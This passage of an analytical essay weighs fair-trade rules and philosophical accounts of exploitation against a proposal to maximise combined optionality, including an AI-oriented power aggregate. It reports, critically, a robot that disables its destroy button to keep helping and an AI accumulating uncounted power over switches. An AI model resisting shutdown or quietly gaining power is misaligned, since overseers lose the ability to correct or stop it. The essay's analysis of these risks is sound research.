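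In the gains column, the weaker party gets less as the formula penalises inequality more heavily. Measured in bits, the weaker party gains more than the stronger party whenever x is above 1.7, so evening out the gains means giving the stronger party more. Someone who asks for "a more egalitarian rule" without saying what it should equalise may get the opposite of what they wanted.

The LessWrong comment is about maximising the parties' optionality, not the increase in it, so levels are the more natural reading. But a levels criterion has little to do with trade. It stops at x = 80 only because the surplus runs out. Without that limit, every levels rule in the table would keep moving units until x was 480 and both parties held 500, which means taking 400 units that the stronger party owned before the deal. If the stronger party acquired those units honestly, it could fairly object that agreeing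 to trade exposes it to this loss, while a rich party that refuses to trade keeps everything.

Gains criteria avoid that complaint because they take the starting positions as given, but their answers then depend on the choice of baseline.

### The Heitzig-Potham aggregate

The most developed formula for combining several people's options is the one Heitzig and Potham designed for AI systems:

P = −log2 of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)

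Here I is one person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. Someone with n sure options has log2 n bits, so at ξ = 1 their term is 1/n. At x = 40 in the running example, the terms are 1/940 and 1/60, which add up to 0.0177, so P is 5.82 bits.

The weaker party's term makes up nearly all of that sum. At x = 0, a small increase in the weaker party's bits raises P 49 times as much as the same increase for the stronger party. At x = 80, the ratio is still 9.

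Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they think such an aggregate should meet. The main ones are:

- Anonymity: it matters how much power people have, but not which person has it.
- Independence: people whose power is the same in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher.
- No weight for the all-powerful: adding a person with unlimited power leaves P as it was.
- Delay invariance: if a delay makes every goal of every person harder to attain by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same.
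- Inequality aversion: moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided that it does not reverse their order.
- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person makes up for them.

Independence, together with some technical conditions, means that the aggregate must be a sum with one term per person. Delay invariance restricts the terms further, because a delay takes the same number of bits from everyone and only three kinds of sum keep their rankings when this happens. We can add up people's numbers of options raised to a positive power (as in the plain sum of holdings), add up their bits, or add up their numbers of options raised to a negative power and prefer the smaller total. The first two kinds violate limited trade-off, because they can grow without limit as one person gains. They also don't reward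 moving bits to the less powerful. Only the negative powers remain, and they give P.

In the running example, this derivation doesn't change the answer. The holdings always add up to 1,000, so P at ξ = 1 equals the sum of bits minus 9.97 for every x. The two rules give different answers when the stronger party can gain a lot.

Suppose the weaker party has one option, or two if it can get treated, and the stronger party has eight. The stronger party could also start a venture that would bring its options to 20, but only if it ends with at least 950 units, so x could not exceed 30 and the weaker party would go untreated. The sum of options is higher with the venture (21, against 10 with the treatment), and so is the sum of bits (4.32 against 4). P is higher with the treatment (0.68, against −0.07 with the venture). This would be true even if the venture opened a million options, because the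 stronger party's term can fall by at most 1/8, while leaving the weaker party untreated raises its term by 1/2.

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in their 2025 version to provide this kind of protection. If two people each have at least one bit, reducing either person from one bit to zero always lowers P, whatever the other gains. The protection weakens as people's options multiply. If two people have the same large number of options, giving one person two more options makes up for taking one option from the other.

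The protection of a person's last bit also weakens in larger groups. With three people who each have two options, the terms add up to 1.5. If one person loses their choice and the other two get five options each, the terms add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is an improvement under P. In general, the gains of k other people who start with one bit each can never outweigh a person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. The limit is one other person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. Protecting the last bit against a thousand others would require a ξ of nearly 10.

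Heitzig and Potham admit that this much inequality aversion may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that each person has some minimal rights. For two parties, ξ = 1 is enough to protect such rights. The defence is good if the last bit is the choice between leaving and staying ill, but less convincing if it is a choice between two flavours of ice cream. When the goals are unweighted, both choices count equally.

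Another oddity is that P falls whenever someone with limited power joins the group, since every person adds a positive term to the sum. If each person has one bit, a group of two has a P of 0 and a group of three has a P of −0.58. This is harmless when the same two parties exist whether or not they trade, but we can't use P to decide whether a stronger party should deal with one poor partner or ten. Heitzig and Potham expect problems from population ethics when their approach covers very large groups.

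### What an AI following the aggregate would do

Heitzig and Potham also work out how an AI system would behave if it chose its actions to raise people's power over the long run. To do this, they extend P to cover future moments and uncertain outcomes, giving extra weight to moments when P is low.

One result is that the system will split a resource equally between two people if they convert it into power in the same way and each extra unit adds no more bits than the one before. This doesn't support x = 40 in the running example, because the two people in the result start from the same position. In the example, the weaker party starts 880 units behind, so the same formula gives it everything.

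The equal split can fail when each extra unit adds more bits than the last. Heitzig and Potham show in their 2025 version that if a person's bits rise with the square of the resource, the system may give everything to one of the two people. Thresholds can have the same effect. Suppose two ill people have 20 units each, each needs 60 to get treated and leave, and the system has 40 to give. An equal split leaves both with 40 units, so neither can get treated and leave. Giving all 40 to one person gets that person treated, and P rises from −1 to −0.58. Few people would call this unfair, though they might want a coin toss to decide who gets treated.

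Commitments matter because people can only use options they know about. In an example from the 2025 version, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and has two buttons. If the robot commits to a meaning for each button, a person who makes no mistakes can get whichever task they want, which counts as 1 bit. If the robot just does A, the person has 0 bits. If the robot plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't say how, the person has to guess, and has a one-half chance of getting the task they want. With the recommended weight on reliability, this counts as −1 bit, which is worse than if the robot ignored the buttons and did A.

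More generally, if the robot can bind itself to any plan and the person is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by committing at the start to what it would have done anyway. This gives a stronger party that wants to increase a weaker party's options a reason to publish its terms in advance.

The results on irreversible change are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that can enable or disable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. The robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would end its help for good. In one calculation from the 2025 version, the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1 per cent chance of pressing each working button at each step. The robot then never enables the destroy button. If the chance of pressing that button is only 0.1 per cent, the robot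 enables it only if the person could attain about 92 or more goals without help.

A stronger party that reasoned like this might refuse to let the weaker party permanently end their dealings, because it thinks ending them would leave the weaker party with too few options. The refusal would raise measured power if the stronger party was right about how useful it is. But a stronger party is a poor judge of how much others need it, so the weaker party would have good reason to worry about such a refusal.

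The evidence for this is almost entirely mathematical. The 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper, which does not seem to have appeared as of October 2026. The 2025 version includes a small simulation in which a locked door blocks a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging for the measure of individual power, but the simulation had only one person, so it could not test how the formula balances one person's power against another's.

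### Whether an AI's own options should count

The sum in P covers only humans, whereas the LessWrong comment proposes maximising the optionality of both agents in the trade, even when the stronger one is an AI system.

If the stronger party in the running example is an AI and the weaker party is a person, the humans-only rule gives the person all 80 units of surplus. It would also require the AI to hand over its own 900 units, except what it could use better on the person's behalf. If the roles are reversed, the person keeps the whole surplus, and the rule also permits taking the AI's 20 units.

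Earlier work has counted the agent's own options. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses *coupled empowerment maximisation* for computer-controlled characters in games, where a character increases its own empowerment while either increasing or reducing another agent's. Increasing both is close to what the LessWrong commenter asked for, but reversing the sign on the other agent's empowerment makes the character an adversary.

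The best argument against counting an AI's options is that it would give the AI a reason to protect itself even when it is no use to anyone. According to *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), an agent that maximises its own empowerment can show behaviour related to self-preservation without any defined goals. P would make this worse because it would also protect the AI's last bit. If shutting down an AI took away its last choice, no benefit to one equally powerful person could justify it. Copying an AI would also be a problem, because two copies that each went from two options to five could outweigh a person's last choice, just as two people could.

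Leaving the AI's power out of the criterion does not remove these dangers. The robot that disables its destroy button counts only human power, but it protects itself because it expects, perhaps wrongly, to be useful. A humans-only rule can also let the AI's power grow unchecked. In another example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. If a box holds ten switches and people can read three, the robot hands over three and keeps seven, because handing over switches that people can't use would only delay the next box. People gain power with each box, but the robot gains more, and its gain is not counted in the sum.

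In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a person whom an assistant's objective ignores. They built small grid worlds with two people, a user and a bystander, and an assistant that could move boxes to clear or block the way. They trained the assistant to increase only the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27 and 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. This loss was a side effect of helping the user. An AI could lose options in the same way if people leave it out of their calculations, and that would matter if the AI has interests of its own.

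*Consider Granting AIs Freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives ethical and practical reasons for granting AI systems rights. It argues that if AIs had rights, they would have less reason to deceive and manipulate people, and people would be better able to gain from trading with them.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AI has aims of its own. A system that wants only to increase human power needs no share of the surplus, and giving it one would be a waste. A system with other aims would see the humans-only rule as a demand to work for nothing and would look for ways around it. Heitzig and Potham are designing a system's aims, so they can reasonably leave the system out of the sum. The LessWrong commenter was describing how two agents who already want different things should trade, and a rule for such a trade has to count both agents.

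Counting a powerful AI would also make little difference. Because P gives little weight to the powerful, an AI that holds 900 units would still give the person all 80. Whether to count the AI matters more when it is the weaker party. The danger of a powerful AI holding on to its options is smaller in that case, though copying could bring it back.

### Giving the stronger party a reason to trade

At x = 80 the stronger party ends with the same 900 units it had before, so the slightest loss or risk is a reason to refuse the trade. If it refuses, the weaker party still has only 20 units and is still ill. Any party that can refuse has this problem. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't, because it has no stake of its own.

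P is 4.29 bits without a deal, 6.20 at x = 60 and 6.49 at x = 80. If we average P over the possible outcomes, asking for all 80 units is better than a certain 60 only if the stronger party would agree at least about 87 per cent of the time. If agreement is less likely than that, a levels criterion that takes refusals into account would favour asking for less than everything, even though it places no value on the stronger party's gain as such.

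Part of the problem comes from treating every unit as an option. If the weaker party's only two goals are to stay or to get treated and leave, its options stop growing at x = 40. A levels criterion that counts goals then gives 40 and 80 the same score, as long as the stronger party's options don't depend on the 40 units in between either. The stronger party can therefore keep those units without lowering the score. But fewer units are left over as the list of goals gets longer. If the weaker party could also start a business with 90 units, only 10 would be left over, and if every few units made a new goal possible, almost none would be.

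Heitzig and Potham also mention using their formula as a constraint, so that a system could pursue some other aim provided that long-term human power did not fall. Applied to P in the running example, this constraint would preserve the stronger party's interest in trading but do nothing for the weaker party. Even at x = 0, P is very slightly higher than without a deal, so an offer of 1 would easily satisfy the constraint.

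Three other remedies do more: guaranteeing the stronger party a minimum gain, switching to a gains criterion, or bringing the weaker party up to a threshold and splitting the rest equally. The table shows their results. It also shows what the stronger party would gain from trading with a less needy partner who already has 60 units, if that trade also produced a surplus of 80.

| Rule | x in the running example | Does the weaker party get treated? | Stronger party's gain | Its gain from a partner with 60 units |
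|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels criterion alone | 80 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Levels criterion with a minimum gain of 10 | 70 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Product of gains in bits | About 32 | No | About 48 | About 44 |
| Threshold of 60 units, then an equal split | 60 | Yes | 20 | 40 |

A guaranteed minimum is the smallest change to the levels criterion. But the criterion always pushes the stronger party down to that minimum, so whoever sets the minimum also determines x. The stronger party would therefore have an incentive to exaggerate what it needs. If it could convince others that it would not trade for less than 79 units, the rule would give the weaker party 1.

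The product of gains doesn't require such a figure, and both parties always gain when the baseline is the disagreement point. However, an x of 32 is not enough for treatment. A fairer baseline would fix that in this example, but it would also lead to a dispute about history.

Starting with a threshold ensures that the weaker party can get treated whenever the surplus is large enough. The weaker party needs 40 units to reach 60, and half of the other 40 brings x to 60. The rule combines the baseline of not suffering, suggested in the thread under *Against Arguments For Exploitation*, with an equal split of the rest. It has the same structure as the repayment of costs in *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, except that the first claim is based on need instead of cost.

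Of the three, the threshold seems to fit the optionality proposal best, because it directs money to where it changes the weaker party's options. But it has a serious side effect. The stronger party gains 20 units from the needy partner and 40 from the one who already has 60, so if it can choose, it will avoid the person the rule was meant to help. Under the product of gains, the needy partner is slightly more profitable, at about 48 units against 44, because need makes that partner settle for less. A fixed minimum gain gives the stronger party no reason to prefer either partner. A threshold rule would therefore work better if many traders adopted it together, or if someone other than the stronger party paid part of the cost of reaching the threshold.

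The threshold rule must also cover cases where the surplus is too small. If treatment and fuel together cost 100 units, the weaker party needs the entire surplus and the stronger party again gains nothing. If they cost 120, even an x of 80 leaves the weaker party stranded with 100 units. Counting only its two goals, no division of the surplus changes its options, although after an equal split it would have 60 units and need only one more good trade to leave.

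## Exploitation in trades that benefit both sides

The LessWrong commenter claimed that maximising two parties' combined optionality would minimise the exploitation of vulnerability. To check this, we need an account of exploitation that doesn't refer to optionality. Philosophers have offered several. They focus on trades that benefit both sides, because harmful exploitation usually involves fraud or force and is easy to condemn.

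In the running example, the weaker party gains at any x above 0. So if a trade at x = 2 is exploitative, the reason can't be that it leaves the weaker party worse off than no trade would.

Exploitation also can't simply mean that the stronger party gets most of the surplus. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water worth almost nothing to the seller. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the trade creates a surplus of about $1 million, and the hiker gets 99.9 per cent of it. If taking the larger share were exploitation, the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

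### Four accounts of exploitation

In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer compares the price people pay with the price in an imaginary competitive market where nobody is misinformed or under undue pressure. John Locke had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a well-supplied one, as long as the buyers could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100.

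Under Wertheimer's test, whether an x of 2 is exploitative in the running example depends on how many people are on each side, because their numbers affect the market price. If several traders wanted the weaker party's work, they would bid x up towards 80, and 2 would be exploitative. If a hundred stranded people offered the same work to a few traders, they would drive x down towards 0, and 2 might be the market price. Wertheimer could still criticise that price, because he accepts that a price can be unjust without being exploitative.

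Much also depends on which pressures are undue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and that isn't unfair. It seems less fair if somebody stole their lunch, or if they are starving. Deciding which pressures the imaginary market should leave out requires a prior view of what people are entitled to, so we again face the problem of choosing a baseline.

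Mikhail Valdman argues in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* that we must not extract excessive benefits from people who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse our offers. Both halves of this condition matter. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) describe a desert café that sells water to thirsty hikers at about the price other customers pay. The hikers can hardly refuse, but the café's profit isn't excessive, so it doesn't exploit them. Malmqvist and Szigeti use the café against Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, who holds that to exploit people is to use them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which would seem to include the café. (Wood does not think exploitation is wrong by definition.)

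The other half of the condition excludes people who could easily say no. *Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson, 2024) describes a hypothetical tenured academic who takes an underpaid side job to fund a photography hobby. The pay is unfair, but the academic could reasonably have refused the job, so this isn't exploitation in Valdman's sense.

An x of 2 clearly meets Valdman's condition, since the weaker party is ill and stranded and the stronger party takes 78 of the 80 units. When x is 40, the weaker party is no better able to refuse, so whether the trade meets the condition depends on whether 40 units is an excessive benefit. The condition doesn't specify how much is excessive. How desperate someone has to be is also open to dispute, and *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) discusses this question.

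In *Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person* (1987), Robert Goodin holds that we have a duty to protect people who are vulnerable to us, and that we exploit them when we press our advantage instead. By this standard, an x of 2 is exploitative because it leaves the weaker party ill when the stronger party could easily have prevented that. An x of 40 pays for treatment and fuel, so it seems to satisfy the duty, whatever share of the surplus it is.

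Small trades are a problem for accounts based on need, because someone who buys a single apple from a poor stallholder can't owe her enough to live on. Two very poor people can also trade fairly with each other even though neither can meet the other's needs. And if people know that others must offer them better terms once they are desperate, some may take reckless gambles at the others' expense.

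Nicholas Vrousalis (2013) defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment, which means using power over someone to gain from them. The price matters much less on this account. Even at an x of 40, the trade can still be exploitative, because the stronger party gains 40 units from someone it has power over. Raising x further does not help unless the stronger party's gain disappears. Ending the stronger party's power would help, and an x of 40 partly does this because the weaker party can leave afterwards.

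| Account | x = 2 | x = 40 | x = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer: worse than a competitive price | Yes, if the market would pay more | Yes, if the market would pay more | No |
| Valdman: excessive benefit from someone who can't reasonably refuse | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Goodin: failing to protect the vulnerable | Yes | No, if treatment and fuel are all it needs | No |
| Vrousalis: domination for self-enrichment | Yes | Yes, if the stronger party's gain comes from its power | No |

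An x of 80 is not exploitative under any of the accounts, because the stronger party then gains nothing. Most of the disagreement is about an x of 40. Ordinary opinion seems closest to the accounts of Valdman and Vrousalis. Ferguson reports a study in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes.

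### The nonworseness claim

Any account that condemns an x of 2 has to answer the nonworseness claim, which came up earlier in connection with sweatshops. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) describes the conflict with this claim as the main reason why voluntary, mutually beneficial exploitation is hard to explain. Applied to the running example, the argument has four premises:

- The stronger party is allowed not to trade at all.
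- At x = 2 both parties agree to the trade, both are better off than without it, and it harms nobody else.
- A trade like this can't be morally worse than no trade.
- Anything that is no worse than a permissible act is also permissible.

It follows that the stronger party may offer 2, or indeed 1.

When a life is at stake, we can doubt that the stronger party is allowed to refuse to trade. Most people think we must save someone from dying if we can do so without much hardship, and a party with 900 units could easily pay for the other's treatment. But rejecting this premise has an awkward result, which Ferguson shows with a case from Vrousalis. Someone finds a person trapped in a pit who will die without help. Demanding an extortionate price for the rescue is wrong, but walking away is surely worse. Likewise, if the stronger party has a duty to help, an x of 2 is wrong but still better than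 refusing to trade.

The premise that both sides gain can also be false. In Basu's example, the landlord leaves the labourer worse off than if they had never met. But many low offers do benefit the people who accept them, so the dispute is over whether such a trade can be morally worse than no trade.

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, thinks critics of sweatshops have not shown that a trade can be exploitative when both sides gain from it. He asks why we blame a company that helps poor workers a little, when we don't blame the many others that do nothing for them. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Serang, Indonesia, earned 5,200 rupiah a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Few people criticise Nike for failing to help the farm workers, who were worse off.

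To blame the company, we would need what Wertheimer called an interaction principle, which holds that dealing with people to our mutual benefit gives us special responsibilities to them that we would not otherwise have. Ruth Sample defended such a principle by arguing that exploiting people degrades them in a way that neglecting them does not. Zwolinski replies that the people we neglect are just as valuable as those we deal with, so it is hard to see why neglect should be the lesser wrong.

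Zwolinski thinks a manager exploits a pregnant worker by threatening to dismiss her for seeking medical help, because the threat violates her rights. He thinks low pay is different, since nobody has a right to be hired at a particular wage.

### What workers' choices show

Zwolinski's main argument is that outsiders who might close a sweatshop, such as governments by banning it or consumers by boycotting it, have two reasons to respect a worker's decision to take a job there. The decision may be an exercise of autonomy over something central to the worker's life, such as feeding a family. It is also evidence of what the worker prefers, even when all the alternatives are bad. If a kidnapper asks his captive which of two meals she would like and then brings her the other one, he wrongs her further by ignoring her choice, even though it was not free.

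He infers from this that taking the job away would probably harm the worker. He also cites other researchers' figures, which suggest that sweatshops in the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Honduras and Nicaragua pay three to seven times the national income. The people who get factory jobs may differ from the average person in skill, health or location, which weakens these comparisons.

An experiment can avoid this problem. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon ran one in Ethiopia and reported it in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018). Five firms were hiring for low-skilled jobs, and almost 1,000 people, mostly young women, applied. Blattman and Dercon randomly assigned the applicants to get a job offer, a grant of about $300 with some business training, or neither.

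About a third of the people who took the jobs quit within a month, and about three quarters quit within a year. After a year the job offers had not raised incomes, because the factories offered more hours than informal work but paid less per hour. Each month in the industry also raised the rate of serious health problems by about one percentage point. The grants, by contrast, raised earnings by about a third.

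Blattman, Dercon and Simon Franklin followed the same people for five years and reported in *Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Jobs on Youth* (2022) that the three groups had almost completely converged. People had left the businesses they started with the grants, and the harm to health from factory work seemed temporary.

The trial supports a modest version of Zwolinski's argument. Many applicants seem to have used factory work as a stopgap while they looked for something better, and a ban would have taken that option away. There is little sign that the jobs widened what people could do later, but they also did not trap people the way low-paid work had trapped the software developers in blackstampede's post. The high rate of quitting also suggests that many workers could reasonably refuse the job. If so, Valdman's account would not count their low pay as exploitation.

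For the optionality criterion, the trial has two large gaps. It compared people within the same towns, so it couldn't measure how a factory's arrival affects everyone's wages. It also didn't vary the wage, so we don't know whether better pay at the same factories would have given workers lasting new options. The grants are some evidence that cash can expand what people do in the short run, but $300 was apparently not enough to change their position permanently.

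### Faraci's reply to the nonworseness claim

A sweatshop owner may be treating workers wrongly even if closing the sweatshop would hurt them. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) imagines an employee who has no better option than a job that pays less than it costs to live, although the owner could pay more and still make a profit. Faraci argues that the owner acts wrongly, but that outsiders shouldn't do anything that would make the owner withdraw the job.

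He shows that these judgements are consistent by deriving both from three principles:

- Making people better off is good but not obligatory.
- If you make people better off, you must divide the gains fairly, as long as you can permissibly do so.
- It is wrong to force people to do what they are morally free not to do.

In the running example, suppose an x of 40 is fair. The stronger party can choose between no trade, an x of 2 and an x of 40. It may refuse to trade, but if it trades, it has to pay 40. If any interference would drive the stronger party away, an outsider can only choose between an x of 2 and no trade. The outsider should then allow the trade, but that doesn't make the offer of 2 acceptable.

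Faraci also explains why a duty that begins only when people trade is less strange than it sounds. The parties to a trade create the surplus together, so the complaint about an x of 2 is that the stronger party has kept too much of what both produced, not that it has helped too little. By contrast, it would be bizarre to say that nobody has to give to charity but anyone who does must give 10 per cent of their income, because that rule would penalise people for being generous.

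This is a good answer to the claim that blaming exploiters is incoherent. As Faraci says, it doesn't prove that exploiters do anything wrong, because someone who thinks that only welfare and autonomy matter can still accept the nonworseness claim. Faraci also constructs a version for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, in which fairness counts for more than welfare when a person can have both and for less when the two conflict. He admits that this weighting is ad hoc.

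The view also has a practical drawback. If the stronger party doesn't want to pay 40, it can avoid doing wrong by not trading. The weaker party then keeps its 20 units and stays ill. A conscientious stronger party will therefore help the weaker one only if it is willing to pay the fair price, or if it has a separate duty to help.

### Does consent cancel the unfairness?

More recently, Ferguson has questioned whether unfairness alone can make exploitation wrong. He grants that unfair terms give people a moral complaint, but argues that they can waive it. On his view, if the weaker party validly consents to an x of 2, the stronger party no longer wrongs the weaker one.

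His main argument compares a low price with a gift. He had an old smartwatch worth about $75, considered selling it to a neighbour for $20, and then gave it to her instead. If he may sell the watch for $75 or give it away, he asks, why would his consent to sell it for $20 be invalid? He makes the same argument about labour, since people may work for a fair wage or volunteer for nothing. We also let people consent to purchases that leave them worse off, such as cigarettes and lottery tickets, so it would be odd if they couldn't consent to a trade that helps them.

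A natural reply is that, unlike a volunteer, an underpaid worker wants more money. Ferguson answers that an employer often can't tell the two apart. If the difference mattered, whether the employer did wrong would depend partly on thoughts it couldn't know.

This answer is weak in the cases that matter here, because a stronger party that offers 2 units to someone visibly ill and short of fuel knows that the other party wants more. The gift comparison also leaves out who sets the terms. The owner of the watch could choose any price from nothing to $75, while the weaker party can only accept 2 units or get nothing.

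Faraci's comparison to a debt fits better. If I owe you $100 and offer you $50, you may accept because you have no way to get the rest, but I still owe you the other $50. Ferguson could object that a debt exists before the offer, while the duty to trade fairly arises only when people trade. The disagreement is therefore about whether the weaker party has a claim to fair terms that it keeps even if it accepts less.

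Ferguson agrees that consent is not always valid. Fraud, pressure that prevents people from thinking clearly, and coercion can each invalidate it. He defines coercion as a threat to do something impermissible. If the stronger party has a duty to save the weaker one, its threat to walk away is coercive, the consent is invalid, and the unfairness of an x of 2 again counts against the stronger party. If it has no such duty, Ferguson would allow an x of 2.

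On this view, whether sweatshop pay is wrong depends largely on how much we owe to strangers. Ferguson thinks that many familiar cases of exploitation are permissible, because the workers understand the terms and the employer had no duty to hire them. Zwolinski holds a similar position but uses the workers' consent mainly to argue that outsiders shouldn't interfere. Ferguson goes further and takes their consent to show that the employer does nothing wrong.

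### Sharing the wage gap

Employers who want to share more than they have to still need a rule for how much to share. In the discussion of *Against Arguments For Exploitation*, one reader suggested paying 20 per cent of the home wage where the local wage is 10 per cent. The reader thought the lower wage morally neutral and, like Zwolinski, reserved the word exploitation for bad treatment, such as longer hours, dangerous conditions or abuse.

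The suggestion could mean a wage fixed at 20 per cent of the home wage, or one that is double the local wage. These are equal only when the local wage is 10 per cent of the home wage. Suppose the home wage is 100, and the employer would otherwise hire at home.

| Local wage | Worker's share of the gain if the pay is 20 | Worker's share of the gain if the pay is double the local wage |
|---|---|---|
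| 5 | 16% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% |
| 18 | 2% | 22% |
| 40 | The worker refuses | 67% |

Doubling the local wage gives the smallest share to the poorest workers. A fixed 20 per cent does the opposite, but stops working once local wages approach it. Neither rule accounts for what the money will buy. In the running example, doubling what the weaker party has without a deal gives an x of 20, which isn't enough for treatment.

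Still, a rule like this is easier to apply than the philosophical accounts, because an employer needs only two published wage figures, not an imaginary market or a list of the worker's possible goals.

### How salvage law limits the price of rescue

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem at sea. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), a ship in distress asked a nearby tug for help, and the tug's master offered a rope for £1,000. The ship's master agreed, but the court found the bargain so unreasonable that it refused to enforce it and awarded the tug £200 instead.

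Even at £1,000, the rescue left the ship's owner far better off than no rescue would have, so the trade benefited both sides. Wertheimer, whose discussion Zwolinski repeats, thought the owner was entitled to a rescue at a reasonable price, so the £1,000 rescue should be compared with that rather than with losing the ship.

The International Convention on Salvage (1989) turns this approach into general rules. A court can cancel or change a salvage contract if the parties made it under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable, or if the payment is far too large or far too small for the service. Danger and inequitable terms resemble Valdman's two conditions, an inability to refuse and excessive benefits.

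But the Convention gives more guidance than Valdman about what a reasonable price is. Courts have to set rewards with a view to encouraging salvage, and they consider:

- the value of the property saved and how far the rescue succeeded;
- the danger, and the risks the rescuers took;
- their skill, speed, time and expenses;
- their efforts to prevent damage to the environment;
- whether they keep ships and equipment ready for rescues, and what that equipment is worth.

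The reward can't exceed the value of the property saved, and the rescuer normally gets nothing if the rescue fails. The listed factors for setting the reward don't include how much the owner would have paid in desperation.

The Convention can limit prices without discouraging rescues because readiness is one of its criteria. Suppose a tug costs £900 a year to keep ready and attempts six rescues, each of which uses £30 of fuel, for a yearly total of £1,080. If two attempts fail and earn nothing, the other four have to bring in £270 each to cover the costs. If courts awarded only the cost of the fuel, owners would lose money and soon stop keeping tugs ready.

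Under the Convention, a ship's master must help anyone in danger of being lost at sea if this is possible without serious danger to the ship and the people on it, and the people saved owe nothing. The Convention doesn't extend this duty to property. The nonworseness argument's premise that refusing to help is permissible therefore fails under the Convention when a life is at stake, but not when only property is.

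Applying these rules to the running example takes some guesswork. If a court cut the stronger party's claim in the same proportion as the tug's, a claim of 78 units would become about 16, and x would be about 64. But the criteria don't require that proportion. A court applying them would consider what the stronger party risked and spent, and what it needs to keep making such trades. Since the surplus of 80 is already net of its ordinary costs, the stronger party's share might well be less than 40. It would be zero if the Convention's rule for saving lives applied.

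### Testing the commenter's claim

The salvage case is also a good test of the claim that maximising combined optionality minimises exploitation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ship is worth £10,000, its owner has another £2,000 on shore, and the tug's owner has £500. Each pound again counts as one option. If the ship's owner pays £p for the rescue, they end with 12,000 − p options and the tug's owner ends with 500 + p.

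Almost all the levels criteria from the previous section (the sum of bits, the smaller holding and the Heitzig-Potham aggregate) are then highest when both sides end with £6,250, which requires a price of £5,750, almost six times the price the court struck down. The exception is the plain sum of holdings, which is the same at every price. Switching to gains makes only a modest difference, since the product of gains in bits is largest at a price of about £4,200.

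The criterion fails here because it is based on who has less, while exploitation depends on who can't refuse. In the sweatshop dispute, the people who have less are also the ones who can't refuse, but this may not be true in a storm. The tug's owner is the poorer of the two but has the stronger bargaining position, because the owner loses little without a deal. On Valdman's account, taking £5,750 for an easy rescue would clearly be exploitation.

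A defender could limit the claim to trades in which the party that can't refuse is also the poorer one. The levels criteria then do much better, because they give x = 80 in the running example if we count every unit as an option, and at x = 80 neither party exploits the other on any of the four accounts. But at x = 80 the stronger party has no reason to trade, and any change that gives it a reason makes exploitation possible again, at least on Vrousalis's account.

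The limited claim fails even without such a change if we count goals instead of units. Suppose treatment and fuel together cost only 22 units, so that the weaker party can get treated and leave once x reaches 2. Its only goals are to stay or to leave, and the stronger party can pursue eight goals, or nine if it ends with at least 978 units. An x of 2 maximises their combined options under the sum, the product and the Heitzig-Potham aggregate, because the weaker party can pursue both its goals and any higher payment would leave the stronger party with eight goals instead of nine. Yet the stronger party has taken 78 of the 80 units from someone who couldn't refuse.

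The desert hiker is in much the same position. Nearly everything else the hiker might do depends on surviving, so losing $1,000 barely changes the number of options the hiker has. A longer list of goals would give the lost money some weight, but whether it gave enough would depend on how we chose the goals.

Another problem is that the criterion depends only on results. Suppose the stronger party immediately offers an x of 40 in one case, and in another gets the weaker party to accept 40 by lying about how much the work is worth. If both cases leave the parties with the same options, the criterion ranks the cases equally, even though fraud makes the weaker party's consent invalid in the second.

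The claim also fails in the other direction, because fair trades often don't maximise combined optionality. The £200 for the tug is one example. Another is working for free for a richer friend, which reduces the giver's options without exploiting anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who split their gains equally but foolishly waste part of them. If each party in the running example took 30 units and they wasted the other 20, the weaker party would end with 50 and go untreated, which would be unfortunate but not unfair.

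Even a price that takes no advantage of the weaker party's need may be too low to meet that need. Suppose the weaker party already had the 60 units it needs to get treated and leave, so it could refuse a trade without danger. Maximising the product of the two parties' gains in bits from that position gives an x of about 36. If the stronger party pays the same 36 units to the real weaker party, it doesn't exploit the weaker party's desperation, but the weaker party ends up with 56 units, four short of what it needs.

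## Harm to third parties and to the weaker party's future position

The LessWrong commenter wanted to minimise exploitation that induces externalities, but did not explain which effects on other people count as externalities or how a trade between two parties would cause them. Some of these effects appear only when many people make the same trade. Others come from what a stronger party does to keep its advantage, and can harm the weaker party itself the next time it bargains.

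### Contracts that are harmless one at a time

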